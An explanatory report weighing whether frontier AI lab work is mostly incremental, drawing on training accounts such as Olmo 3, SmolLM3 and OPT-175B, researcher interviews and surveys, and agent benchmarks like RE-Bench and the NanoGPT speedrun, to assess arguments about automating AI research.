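# Is Frontier AI Lab Work Mostly Incremental Improvement of Existing Code?

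## The question and the background it needs

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their staff look for new kinds of model. Many others work on making existing systems faster, cheaper or somewhat more capable. The balance between the two matters for forecasts of automated AI research, in which AI systems would build better AI systems.

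In many tests of AI's ability to do AI lab work, an agent (a model that can write and run programs over many steps) starts with working code and tries to improve its score. Agents now do very well on several of these tests. The results bear directly on how soon labs could automate their work if that work is mostly improving existing code, but are a weaker guide otherwise.

### How a lab builds a model

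A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Frontier labs publish little about how they build their models. Some of the fullest public accounts come from two smaller-scale open projects, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face.

Staff start by gathering web pages, scientific papers and computer code, removing duplicates, throwing out poor material and deciding how much of each kind to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes this mix while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. Engineers track the loss, a measure of prediction error, which should fall as training goes on.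 For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips.

Post-training shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The Olmo team trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This took about nine days. The team ran these stages several times with different settings because, as they explain, the theory is too undeveloped for them to predict which settings will work.

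All of this runs on infrastructure that engineers have to build and maintain. It includes software that divides the training across many chips and restarts it after a crash, as well as kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Even with custom kernels and other optimizations, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used only about 41% of its chips' theoretical capacity in pretraining, and each additional percentage point means more training for the same money.

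Labs also need evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, and good ones are hard to make. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and coding questions, so a test that works on the finished model may be useless for comparing early experiments. Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer. This probability can rise well before the model starts getting answers right.

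Those early experiments take up much of the effort. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of them. The SmolLM3 team started from a design that already worked, changed one thing at a time in a small trial run, and kept a change only if it helped. They ran more than 100 trials, which together with debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. The team found that they could safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurt a small one, but that changes that helped a small model sometimes failed at full size.

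At commercial labs the final run seems to take an even smaller share. Denain and Wu (2026), writing for the research institute Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that it took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing costs in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide error bars, but all three are well below half.

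### Incremental work and changes of method

Incremental work, as the term is used here, means tuning, repairing, speeding up or extending a system that already works, without changing its basic method. Three examples:

- **Changing a learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and a schedule lowers it over the course of a run. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team followed a schedule meant for 5 trillion tokens through its first half, then stretched the second half so that the run would cover the whole data mix once.
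- **Speeding up a kernel.** Suppose one kernel writes a result to memory and the next kernel reads it straight back. An engineer can merge the two so that the result never leaves the chip. The calculation is the same and takes less time.
- **Extending a data filter.** A simple filter keeps or drops each document according to its quality. The Olmo team went further and let the better documents appear more often in the training mix.

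The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, was a change of method. Leading language models before it mostly read text in order, carrying a running summary from one word to the next. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on any earlier one, so chips can process a whole passage at once during training. Tuning the older design would not have produced this one. Hugging Face points out that model families as different as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3 still use the transformer nearly a decade later.

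Some advances are hard to classify as either incremental improvements or breakthroughs. Muon is an optimizer, the part of the training code that works out how to change the parameters after each step. It replaced a basic component without changing the transformer. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, counts Muon as a breakthrough, and the makers of large models such as Kimi K2 have adopted it. Someone else could reasonably call it an incremental improvement to existing code. Any figure for the incremental share of lab work depends on how its author classifies such cases.

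### What a starter-code optimization task is

In a starter-code optimization task, an agent gets working code and a scoring rule, and has to improve the score within a time or compute limit. For example, a script might train a small language model to a certain loss in 60 minutes, and the agent has to reach the same loss sooner on the same chips and data. The agent swaps in a faster library and gets the time down to 45 minutes. It then adds a merged kernel and a new learning-rate schedule, which bring the time down to 30 minutes. A further change cuts the run to 20 minutes but misses the target loss, so it does not count. The agent undoes that change, and its final score is a twofold speedup.

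The closest real counterpart is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on eight chips. METR reports that between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns this history into a formal test for AI agents, with 19 tasks drawn from the human records and a limit of 60 minutes on each run of an agent's code.

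Anthropic gives a similar job to every model it releases. As *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes it, the model receives code for training a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world training speedups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

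In each of these cases, before the agent begins, somebody has already picked the system to improve, decided that speed matters most and chosen a measure meant to guard against a worse model. Choosing that measure is harder than it looks. Hugging Face gives the example of training on Wikipedia, which produces a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because the text is easier to predict, but does not necessarily produce a more capable model.

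### Clark's argument

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that AI systems could advance AI research without having radical ideas. His essay, *Automating AI Research*, appeared in his newsletter, Import AI.

He begins by observing that AI systems are made of software. Models have become very good at writing code and can work on a task for hours without supervision. Many of an AI researcher's daily tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, would take a person only a few hours each, so models can now do them.

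In Clark's account, the field advances when people take a system that performs well, scale up some part of it, such as the amount of data or computation, and see what breaks. They then find an engineering fix and scale it up again. Clark thinks ideas that change the method are rare, and gives as examples the transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. He regards the rest as mostly "unglamorous 'meat and potatoes' engineering work". Even much of what people call research, he says, consists of rerunning an existing experiment with different settings, which an AI system can choose.

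Clark then cites benchmark results on adapting models and speeding up training, research on using AI to write kernels, and agents that can direct other agents and so combine many small jobs into a large one. He concludes that even fairly uncreative AI systems could improve themselves, although more slowly than systems that have new ideas. This is a large part of why he thinks it more likely than not that, by the end of 2028, a model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved.

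He thinks AI can automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but adds that it "is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate". Some research may require skills that engineering does not, and he cites the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting full automation sooner.

Most of the argument rests on Clark's description of how the field advances, which he supports with an insider's judgement and a few examples. He does not count hours or list improvements by size. The Anthropic article makes the same point in similar words, but Clark wrote it with his colleague Marina Favaro, so it is not independent support. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, provides some outside support. It describes lab research as far more often a "grinding pursuit" of small gains than a search for new paradigms, though it does not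 measure this either.

The question also leaves open whether "mostly" refers to staff time or to progress. A lab's staff could spend nine-tenths of their time on small fixes while half of the lab's progress came from a single idea. Clark's conclusion depends on small fixes accounting for much of the progress, and figures on staff time would not show whether they do.

Favaro and Clark's distinction between engineering and research helps with his caveat. They define engineering as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. As of June 2026, they reported that Anthropic's model Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals, in engineering as well as in research. So deciding what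 is worth doing may be the harder part to automate in both kinds of work.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The debate tends to run together three claims:

1. Most work at frontier labs is incremental.
2. Starter-code optimization tasks represent that work.
3. Success on those tasks implies that AI can automate AI research.

Even if lab work is overwhelmingly incremental, the tasks could still represent it badly. The SmolLM3 team had to restart its main training run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that appeared only at scale. Fixing it was incremental work, since the method stayed the same. But the team first had to notice that something was wrong, whereas the tasks start with a script, a target and the knowledge that a better version exists. METR cautions that training the speedrun's model, with 124 million parameters, probably looks very different from training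 one with more than 100 billion, and that pretraining is only one part of AI development. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of its tricks are unlikely to work on larger models.

If the tests match lab work poorly, they are weaker evidence, but that would not show that AI is bad at the work they leave out. Favaro and Clark describe Claude succeeding at work unlike anything in a starter-code task. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

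Even if the tasks match incremental work perfectly and AI can do all of it, people might still have to do the rest. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new ones. Automating the work of the 800 would leave the lab dependent on the other 200 for new directions, and someone would still have to decide whose experiments get the chips. The essay also suggests that if human staff had already been finding most of the improvements worth having, automated researchers might raise the yearly rate of efficiency gains by only a fifth. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lab could automate most of its jobs and see only a modest change in its results.

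Some of Clark's critics hold roughly this view. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* quotes the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists but not research taste (skill at choosing problems and experiments and at reading results) or the planning of a long research programme. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, accepts that AI is transforming engineering and research jobs but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden runaway acceleration in AI progress. Favaro and Clark argue that a model without good taste would still speed up research considerably, because each person could direct far more work. Bradley and Lambert could accept much of that without accepting that AI will soon do the research alone.

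Evidence that lab work depends heavily on new ideas would not prove Clark wrong either, because AI systems might come to supply the ideas as well. He already took that possibility seriously in May 2026.

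## What lab staff spend their time on

Frontier labs do not publish time sheets, so the evidence on how their staff spend their time comes from researchers describing their own jobs and from the records that teams keep while training a model. Most of this evidence supports the claim that frontier lab work is mostly incremental, at least when measured by staff time. But few of the people and projects it covers are from the largest labs, and much of it dates from before AI agents could do serious research work.

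### Eight researchers in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on hour-long interviews carried out for Epoch AI with eight AI researchers and engineers. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Half had helped develop large language models at frontier labs or on leading open projects.

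They described their work as a loop in which a researcher comes up with a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, studies the results and starts again. Within the design stage, Owen separates prototype engineering (getting a first version of an idea to work) from performance engineering (improving something measurable, such as speed, in an existing system). Performance engineering usually involves changing a mature codebase, so it is the closest of these activities to a starter-code optimization task.

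Six of the eight researchers stressed the importance of planning and choosing the right hypothesis, but their descriptions suggest this takes little time of its own. All eight said engineering and debugging were important and could be very time-consuming. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working. The more senior researchers spent less time on code because they increasingly managed the people who wrote it.

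Researchers who ran large experiments also had to schedule and monitor them. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs and when each was due to run. Another launched batches of experiments and then had to make sure that faults in the computing cluster didn't stop them. Researchers who worked at small scale barely mentioned such tasks. Frontier labs run experiments at enormous scale, so the interviews probably understate how much time their staff spend keeping experiments running.

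The interviews indicate that in 2024, researchers spent much less time coming up with ideas than making them work. They don't show that all the time spent making ideas work went on incremental improvements. Building the first prototype of a radically new model is also engineering, and could easily take longer than tuning an old one. Debugging is also hard to separate from thinking. When an experiment gives a strange result, the researcher has to guess at a cause and devise a way to test the guess, which repeats the research loop on a smaller scale.

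Even that is based on eight people's impressions. Owen did not time anyone, and suggests a follow-up study could use screen recordings to find out how staff spend their time.

### What the researchers made of two tests

Owen also described two tests of AI agents that were then being developed, and asked what it would mean if an AI system could do tasks like those in the tests.

In one experiment, the agent receives a codebase and a trained model and must replace the model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, which saves computation by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. The agent then trains the altered model a little further and measures its performance. Five of the eight thought that an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments like this would significantly speed up AI research. One of the five, who had spent at least a month implementing different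 versions of sparse attention, said that "60% of my time would be automated". The other three expected little effect, and one of them put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Both estimates could be right, since the two researchers had different jobs. Implementing known variants was a large part of the first researcher's project. The second thought this particular code was not very complex, and also doubted that handing over implementation would help with work nobody had done before. This researcher argued that you see every decision the code involves when you write it yourself, and that you need to have seen those decisions to work out what went wrong later.

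In the other test, the agent has to fix a bug in code written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The chip runs several streams of operations at once, and they interfere with each other. Six of the eight researchers thought that an agent able to debug errors like this would meaningfully speed up research. Most were reluctant to say by how much, but one guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work. The objection this time was that the bug produces an error message. Code that runs without one but gives the wrong answer is much harder to fix, and several of the researchers wanted tests that included such cases.

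Six of the eight researchers expected that automating one or both kinds of task would substantially affect their work, for example by taking over at least half of their hours. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a shorter account of the same study, Owen (2024) concluded that the researchers disagreed mainly about when AI would automate engineering, and much less about which tasks mattered.

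These reactions are often relevant to arguments about AI research benchmarks, but neither test is a starter-code optimization task, in which the agent has to find its own way of raising a score. In the sparse attention test, someone has already decided what to change, and in the debugging test, the agent has a fault to remove. When Owen asked for ideas for harder tests, one researcher suggested giving the agent a working system and having it choose a change that would improve performance. Owen listed this among the tasks that would be especially hard to automate. The simplest form of this task, which looked especially hard in 2024, is now a standard test, though the researcher may have had in mind a much larger system than the small training scripts that agents now speed up.

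One of the researchers noted that neither of the two tests covered building and refining datasets, which takes a lot of effort. Another suggested looking for especially labour-intensive work, such as "babysitting training runs". Five said that if they were designing an evaluation, they would measure how much faster researchers work with AI tools instead of testing agents on their own.

That preference made sense given what they expected. Six of the eight thought that over the next five years AI would mostly assist them, without fully automating any significant task. The other two predicted that within that time agents would implement and run experiments from a plain-language description. Their prediction was closer, since Claude was at least matching skilled people at well-specified experiments within two years of Owen's report, according to Favaro and Clark. The interviews therefore describe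 well how researchers spent their time before that change, but are a poor guide to how they spend it now.

### Anthropic's staff in 2025

A larger study covers an early stage of the change. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 transcripts, from February and August 2025, of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent.

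Among those surveyed, the most common daily use of Claude was debugging (55%), followed by understanding existing code (42%) and adding new features (37%). Fewer people used it daily for high-level design. Debugging and understanding code both involve existing code, so these results are consistent with staff mostly building on earlier work.

The figures describe what people used Claude for, though, not how they spent their days. Staff said they tended to keep high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organization. A survey of AI use will therefore understate how common such work is.

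The sample is also broader than the question requires, because it includes people who build Anthropic's products as well as people who train its models. Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, placed their jobs on a five-point scale from "all research" to "all engineering", but the main results pool everyone together. The transcripts are more helpful because Anthropic sorted them by team. In August 2025, 54.6% of the pretraining team's Claude Code use was for building new features, much of it running extra experiments. That category covers anything from a small variation on an existing run to a new kind of model, so the figure doesn't show how much of the team's work was incremental.

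Over the six months, staff gave Claude larger jobs. New features rose from 14.3% of Claude Code transcripts to 36.9%, and code design and planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Claude's longest run of actions without human input in each transcript grew from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. These shares and averages do not show how much total work grew.

Many engineers said they were turning into managers of AI agents. One estimated their job had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code rather than writing it. People handed Claude tasks that were self-contained, dull or easy to check, and used it in about 59% of their work. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They mostly worked alongside Claude and checked what it produced. On average they believed it made them 50% more productive, but some spent more time on certain tasks than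 before because they had to clean up code they had not written and did not fully understand.

Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Some of this work was exploratory, and some produced small conveniences, such as a dashboard or tidier code, that nobody had found worth the effort. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. This additional work makes it harder to measure incremental work by staff time. When small improvements take less effort, a lab will make more of them, while its staff spend fewer hours on each. Incremental changes could then make up a growing share of the lab's output even as they take up less of its employees' time.

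Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in the study. About half of the respondents answered a general call on internal message channels. The rest were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly, fewer than a third of whom replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, and employees have a reason to speak well of their company's product. The study is also old for this field. Anthropic's best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but by June 2026 an engineer could hand Claude an entire investigation, as with the crashing training jobs.

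### Keeping a training run alive

Records made during the work are less likely than interviews to leave out the tedious parts, and one of the fullest comes from Meta. Between November 2021 and January 2022, Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model meant to be roughly equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the company's notes on the project, including a logbook of the day-to-day training. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page about the model, the logbook runs to 114 pages and documents the on-call engineers who kept the training going. The same page estimates that the run made progress only about 52% to 59% of the time.

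*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months of training on 992 chips. Each time, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). They replaced more than 100 machines in all, and estimated that at least 70 other restarts happened automatically.

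The other source of trouble was the model itself, whose loss sometimes shot up when it should have been falling. The engineers could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Early on, they also tightened the limit on how far a single step could move the parameters. At one point they switched to a simpler, older optimizer, but progress soon stalled, so they switched back. Updating one of their software libraries helped with both stability and speed.

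All of these changes were repairs or adjustments, and Zhang and colleagues had largely copied the starting architecture and settings from GPT-3. But their goal was to match an existing model and share it with other researchers, so the project called for little invention. The logbook also records a training run, and teams mostly look for new ideas before a run begins.

Ordinary software, rather than AI agents, has since taken over much of this repetitive labour. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 chips over 54 days. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions* put the failure rate at about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. A talk published on sam.onl (2026), which compares this run with OPT-175B's, reports that Llama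 3 suffered 419 failures and that automated systems recovered from 99% of them. That left about four for people to handle, compared with at least 35 for OPT-175B, even though Llama 3's cluster was more than 16 times the size. The engineers presumably moved on to other problems.

### Four faults in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 project ran into some of those problems. The team had tested its design in small trials before starting the main run on 384 chips. It describes four faults that the trials had not revealed.

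Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The team's monitoring showed that the worst slowdowns coincided with slow reads from disk. The dataset took up 24 terabytes, and the shared storage system was so full that it kept moving parts of the data somewhere slower. So the team copied the whole dataset onto every machine and kept a spare loaded in case one failed.

The training speed still dropped from time to time. The team could reproduce the problem on any single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault. When they configured the software for a much shorter run and changed nothing else, the drops shrank. This led them to the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the chips, which was building an index that kept growing during training. They replaced the dataloader with the one from their previous model.

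That restored the speed but made the loss noisier. The replacement read long documents straight through, so one long, poor-quality file could fill a batch, the set of passages a model learns from in a single step. The team remembered a similar bug from a few years earlier, and fixed this one by shuffling the data in advance.

The last fault made the team restart training after a trillion tokens. The loss was still falling and nothing looked wrong in the logs, but the model was doing worse on test questions than its smaller predecessor, SmolLM2, had done at the same stage. The team had already tested every change to the architecture and the data, so they suspected the code that split the model across chips, which SmolLM2 had not needed. They trained a small model with and without the splitting, and the split version was worse. Chips holding different parts of the model had all used the same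 random seed to set their starting parameters, so parts that should have started out independent were correlated. The team fixed this with a couple of lines of code, within a day of noticing the gap in performance.

Like the bugs Owen's sceptic had in mind, this one gave no error message and produced a plausible but disappointing result. Fixing it was incremental work by any definition, as were the other three repairs. But finding the causes took careful reasoning, well-chosen experiments and, in one case, remembering something similar, so a high proportion of incremental work does not mean that most of the work is easy.

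### Sorting the changes

Hugging Face describes the project in enough detail for a rough count of the main changes that went into the SmolLM3 base model (the model before post-training). The table below counts each choice or repair used in the finished run as one change, however many trials it took. It leaves out anything the team kept from SmolLM2 or tested and rejected. A change counts as a new method if it made some part of the model work by a different technique, even if someone else invented it. This rule makes the work look more novel than most definitions would.

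| Kind of change | What the team did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Enlarged the model from 1.7 to 3 billion parameters; changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens; exempted one group of parameters from weight decay, which steadily shrinks them; chose a learning rate; chose a schedule for lowering it; trained on longer passages in two steps near the end; adjusted the encoding of word positions to suit them | 7 |
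| Data work | Set the balance between two collections of English web pages; added small reference sources; set the shares of other languages, code and mathematics (three changes); brought in better code and mathematics for the second stage; added reasoning examples for the third; added more of these while lengthening the passages | 8 |
| Systems repair | Moved the data onto each machine; replaced the dataloader; reshuffled the data; corrected the random seeds | 4 |
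| New method | Let groups of attention heads share stored information; removed position information from every fourth layer; stopped tokens from drawing on unrelated documents; stretched the position encoding so that the finished model could read longer texts | 4 |

On this count, 19 of the 23 changes (83%) were incremental. The other four were new methods, all from papers that other researchers had published. If a new method has to be the team's own invention or replace the transformer, the incremental share rises to 100%. Counting the new tokenizer and the weight decay exemption as new methods would lower it to 74% (17 of 23).

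The result also depends on what counts as one change. The first five items of data work together make up the mix for the first stage of training, and could reasonably count as one change. New methods would then account for 4 changes out of 19, or 21% instead of 17%. None of these choices alters the overall picture for SmolLM3, but quoting any of the percentages as a measurement would be a mistake.

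The count also doesn't reflect effort. Correcting the seeds took almost no code, but Hugging Face reports that the restart and the debugging around it used 46,080 chip-hours, about a tenth of the computing for the pretraining project. In the table, a small addition to the data mix counts the same as nearly doubling the size of the model. The count doesn't measure how much each change improved the result, either.

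Hugging Face's circumstances also pushed the team towards incremental work. They wanted a model small enough to run on a phone and had roughly three months to build it. They rejected a mixture-of-experts design mainly because it would use too much memory on a phone, and partly because their training software did not yet support it. They advise other teams against chasing every new paper that promises a marginal gain, unless those teams have plenty of resources or are researching architectures. Frontier labs have the resources, and some of their staff do that kind of research.

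A table for one of the larger Chinese models would probably have more in its last row. DeepSeek-V2 introduced a new form of attention that greatly compresses the information a model stores as it reads. Kimi K2 used the Muon optimizer when almost every other major model still used a version of the older Adam. But these teams still built on existing designs. Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, much as Meta based Llama 3 on Llama 2 and the Qwen team based its first models on Llama. The Olmo 3 team's repeated post-training runs were also trial and error within a known method.

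Published accounts of these models are likely to understate the routine work, because researchers write papers to report what is new and rarely mention time spent on problems such as a faulty dataloader. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3, made this complaint about technical reports in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, where he said that "most of the decisions that actually mattered" never reach the final paper. The SmolLM3 account may have the opposite bias, because the team wrote it partly to show the mess that other reports leave out, and dramatic bugs are more interesting to read about than uneventful monitoring.

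The biggest gap in the evidence is at the largest closed labs. Owen spoke to only three people who worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs, and Anthropic's survey covers a single company. Neither OPT-175B nor SmolLM3 was meant to be the most capable model available. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind might spend more time on new methods, because they have the money to try them and reach the limits of the old ones first. They might equally spend less, because larger clusters break more often and a small gain in efficiency is worth far more on a run that costs hundreds of times as much.

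## How starter-code optimization tasks work and how AI systems score on them

The SmolLM3 team spent much of its effort working out whether each change had helped. In a starter-code optimization task, a scoring rule written in advance shows whether a change helped, often within minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of changes without asking anyone. The rule also lets researchers compare agents with each other and with people. But what a score means depends on how good the starting code was, how long the agent had and what the score is compared with.

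### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at machine learning engineering. It has seven tasks, which METR calls environments.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a model further, without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
| Optimize a kernel | Write a fast kernel for a running-total calculation | Logarithm of the running time |
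| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose table for turning tokens into numbers has become scrambled | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling law experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Quality of the chosen settings and accuracy of the predicted loss |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without common operations such as division | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) |
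| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Use reinforcement learning to make an old model answer questions | Share of answers that a judge model prefers |
| Rust scaffolding | Write a program that gets GPT-3.5 to solve contest problems in the Rust programming language | Share of problems solved |

The script and kernel tasks are the purest examples of starter-code optimization. The scaling law task fits less well because the agent submits a prediction rather than better code.

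In each environment the agent gets written instructions, a starting solution, a scoring function and a computer, usually with one or more high-end chips. Human experts got the same materials and had eight hours. METR also wrote a strong reference solution for each environment, which it used to set the scale of the scores and did not show to participants.

Seconds, losses and percentages can't be averaged together, so METR puts them all on one scale:

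normalized score = (score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

The starting solution scores 0, the reference solution scores 1, and any score above 1 beats the reference. The formula also works when lower numbers are better, as with time or loss, because the top and bottom of the fraction are both negative.

Suppose a starting script takes 400 seconds, the reference solution takes 100, and an agent's version takes 200. In base-2 logarithms these times are about 8.64, 6.64 and 7.64, so the agent's normalized score is (7.64 − 8.64) ÷ (6.64 − 8.64), or 0.5. Logarithms give each halving of the time equal credit, and the agent made one of the reference solution's two halvings. With plain seconds the agent would have scored 0.67, because the first halving saves 200 seconds and the second only 100. An agent that reached 50 seconds would score 1.5 on the logarithmic scale.

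An agent with a normalized score of 0.5 may have done far less than half the work, or far more. The second halving might take a person ten times as long as the first, or it might come from a single library call. The scale also depends on how far METR's staff optimized the reference solution.

To compare AI agents with people, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. About 82% of these attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat the reference. When everyone had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. At eight hours, the people scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best counted, the people scored about twice as high as the best agent. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any expert, and agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people.

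The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, notes that repeated attempts helped the agents a good deal but did not bring them level with the top experts. An agent could beat a person in two hours but lose over a longer period. In METR's later explanation, which it calls the apple-picking model, agents could find only certain kinds of improvement and soon had few left to find, while people worked more slowly but could find a wider range.

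These results are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table compiled from METR's published run logs, gives the share of runs in which each model passed. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, passed 8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, passed 62% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, passed 97%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25% of the time, compared with 38% for the company's earlier GPT-5.

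A pass means a run cleared a fixed threshold. The table doesn't show by how much, and it can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from the stronger models that followed it. With a pass rate of 97%, this form of RE-Bench has almost no room left to measure further progress.

### Anthropic's training-speed task

In Anthropic's task, a model speeds up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor rather than an AI chip. The score is the average speedup over the supplied code. No reference solution sets a maximum score, so the task should be able to measure improvement for longer than one with a capped score.

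Clark collected results in which Claude Opus 4 made the code an average of 2.9 times faster in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times in November 2025, Opus 4.6 reached 30 times in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

So by late 2025 Claude was well past what a person would be likely to do in a working day, though how far past is harder to say. A speedup of 52 times is equivalent to making the code four times faster, doing that again, and then nearly a third time. The later gains may be much harder to find than the first, or they may follow quickly once someone has rewritten the slowest part, so scaling up the estimate of four to eight hours would be guesswork.

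Results like these led Anthropic to change how it viewed its automated tests of AI research. Its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, said the model had saturated most of them, so they could no longer help rule out the level of autonomy they were meant to detect. A model's speedup can keep rising even after a test stops being useful for this purpose.

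### The NanoGPT speedrun

Large gains are harder to find in the NanoGPT speedrun than in code that nobody has tried very hard to improve, because dozens of people have spent two years looking for every second they could save.

The target is a loss of 3.28 on web text the model has not seen, and the eight chips are Nvidia H100s. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, entries in the main contest may use at most about 124 million active parameters per token. Contestants may change the architecture, optimizer, settings and kernels, but not the chips or the target. Running times and losses vary between runs, so a new record needs repeated runs to show that it was more than luck.

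Early tests on the speedrun measured whether agents could reproduce improvements people had already made. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, the agent gets the script from one human record and tries to reproduce the next improvement. It may also get hints, which range from pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English) to a description like one in a research paper. In 2025, agents struggled to match the human improvements even with detailed hints.

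By April 2026, AI agents had contributed to four of the actual records. METR notes that each record came from a system a specialist team had built for this kind of research, and that each also credits a human. Locus, from the company Intology, merged two steps of the loss calculation into one kernel. Station, from Dualverse AI, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than a random selection of recent human ones. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came first or how much direction people gave the systems.

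For a cleaner comparison, METR (2026) ran six general-purpose models on the speedrun itself in July 2026. Each agent started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and had up to five days and a budget of up to $10,000 for chips and its own running costs. It could use 32 chips at once and score its work an unlimited number of times.

METR then estimated what the same improvement would have cost with human labour. It asked two of the most successful contributors about six of their records, which had taken around 140 hours and together cut the training time by 9.8%. From this and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR put the figure at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. That is probably too low, because it leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor also spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas.

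METR used these figures to calculate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person becomes better value than the agent.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement, as the apparent gains in their logs disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, or a little over a second, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR considered gains of this size equivalent to one or two typical human contributions, and concluded that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun.

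The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could find each 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400.

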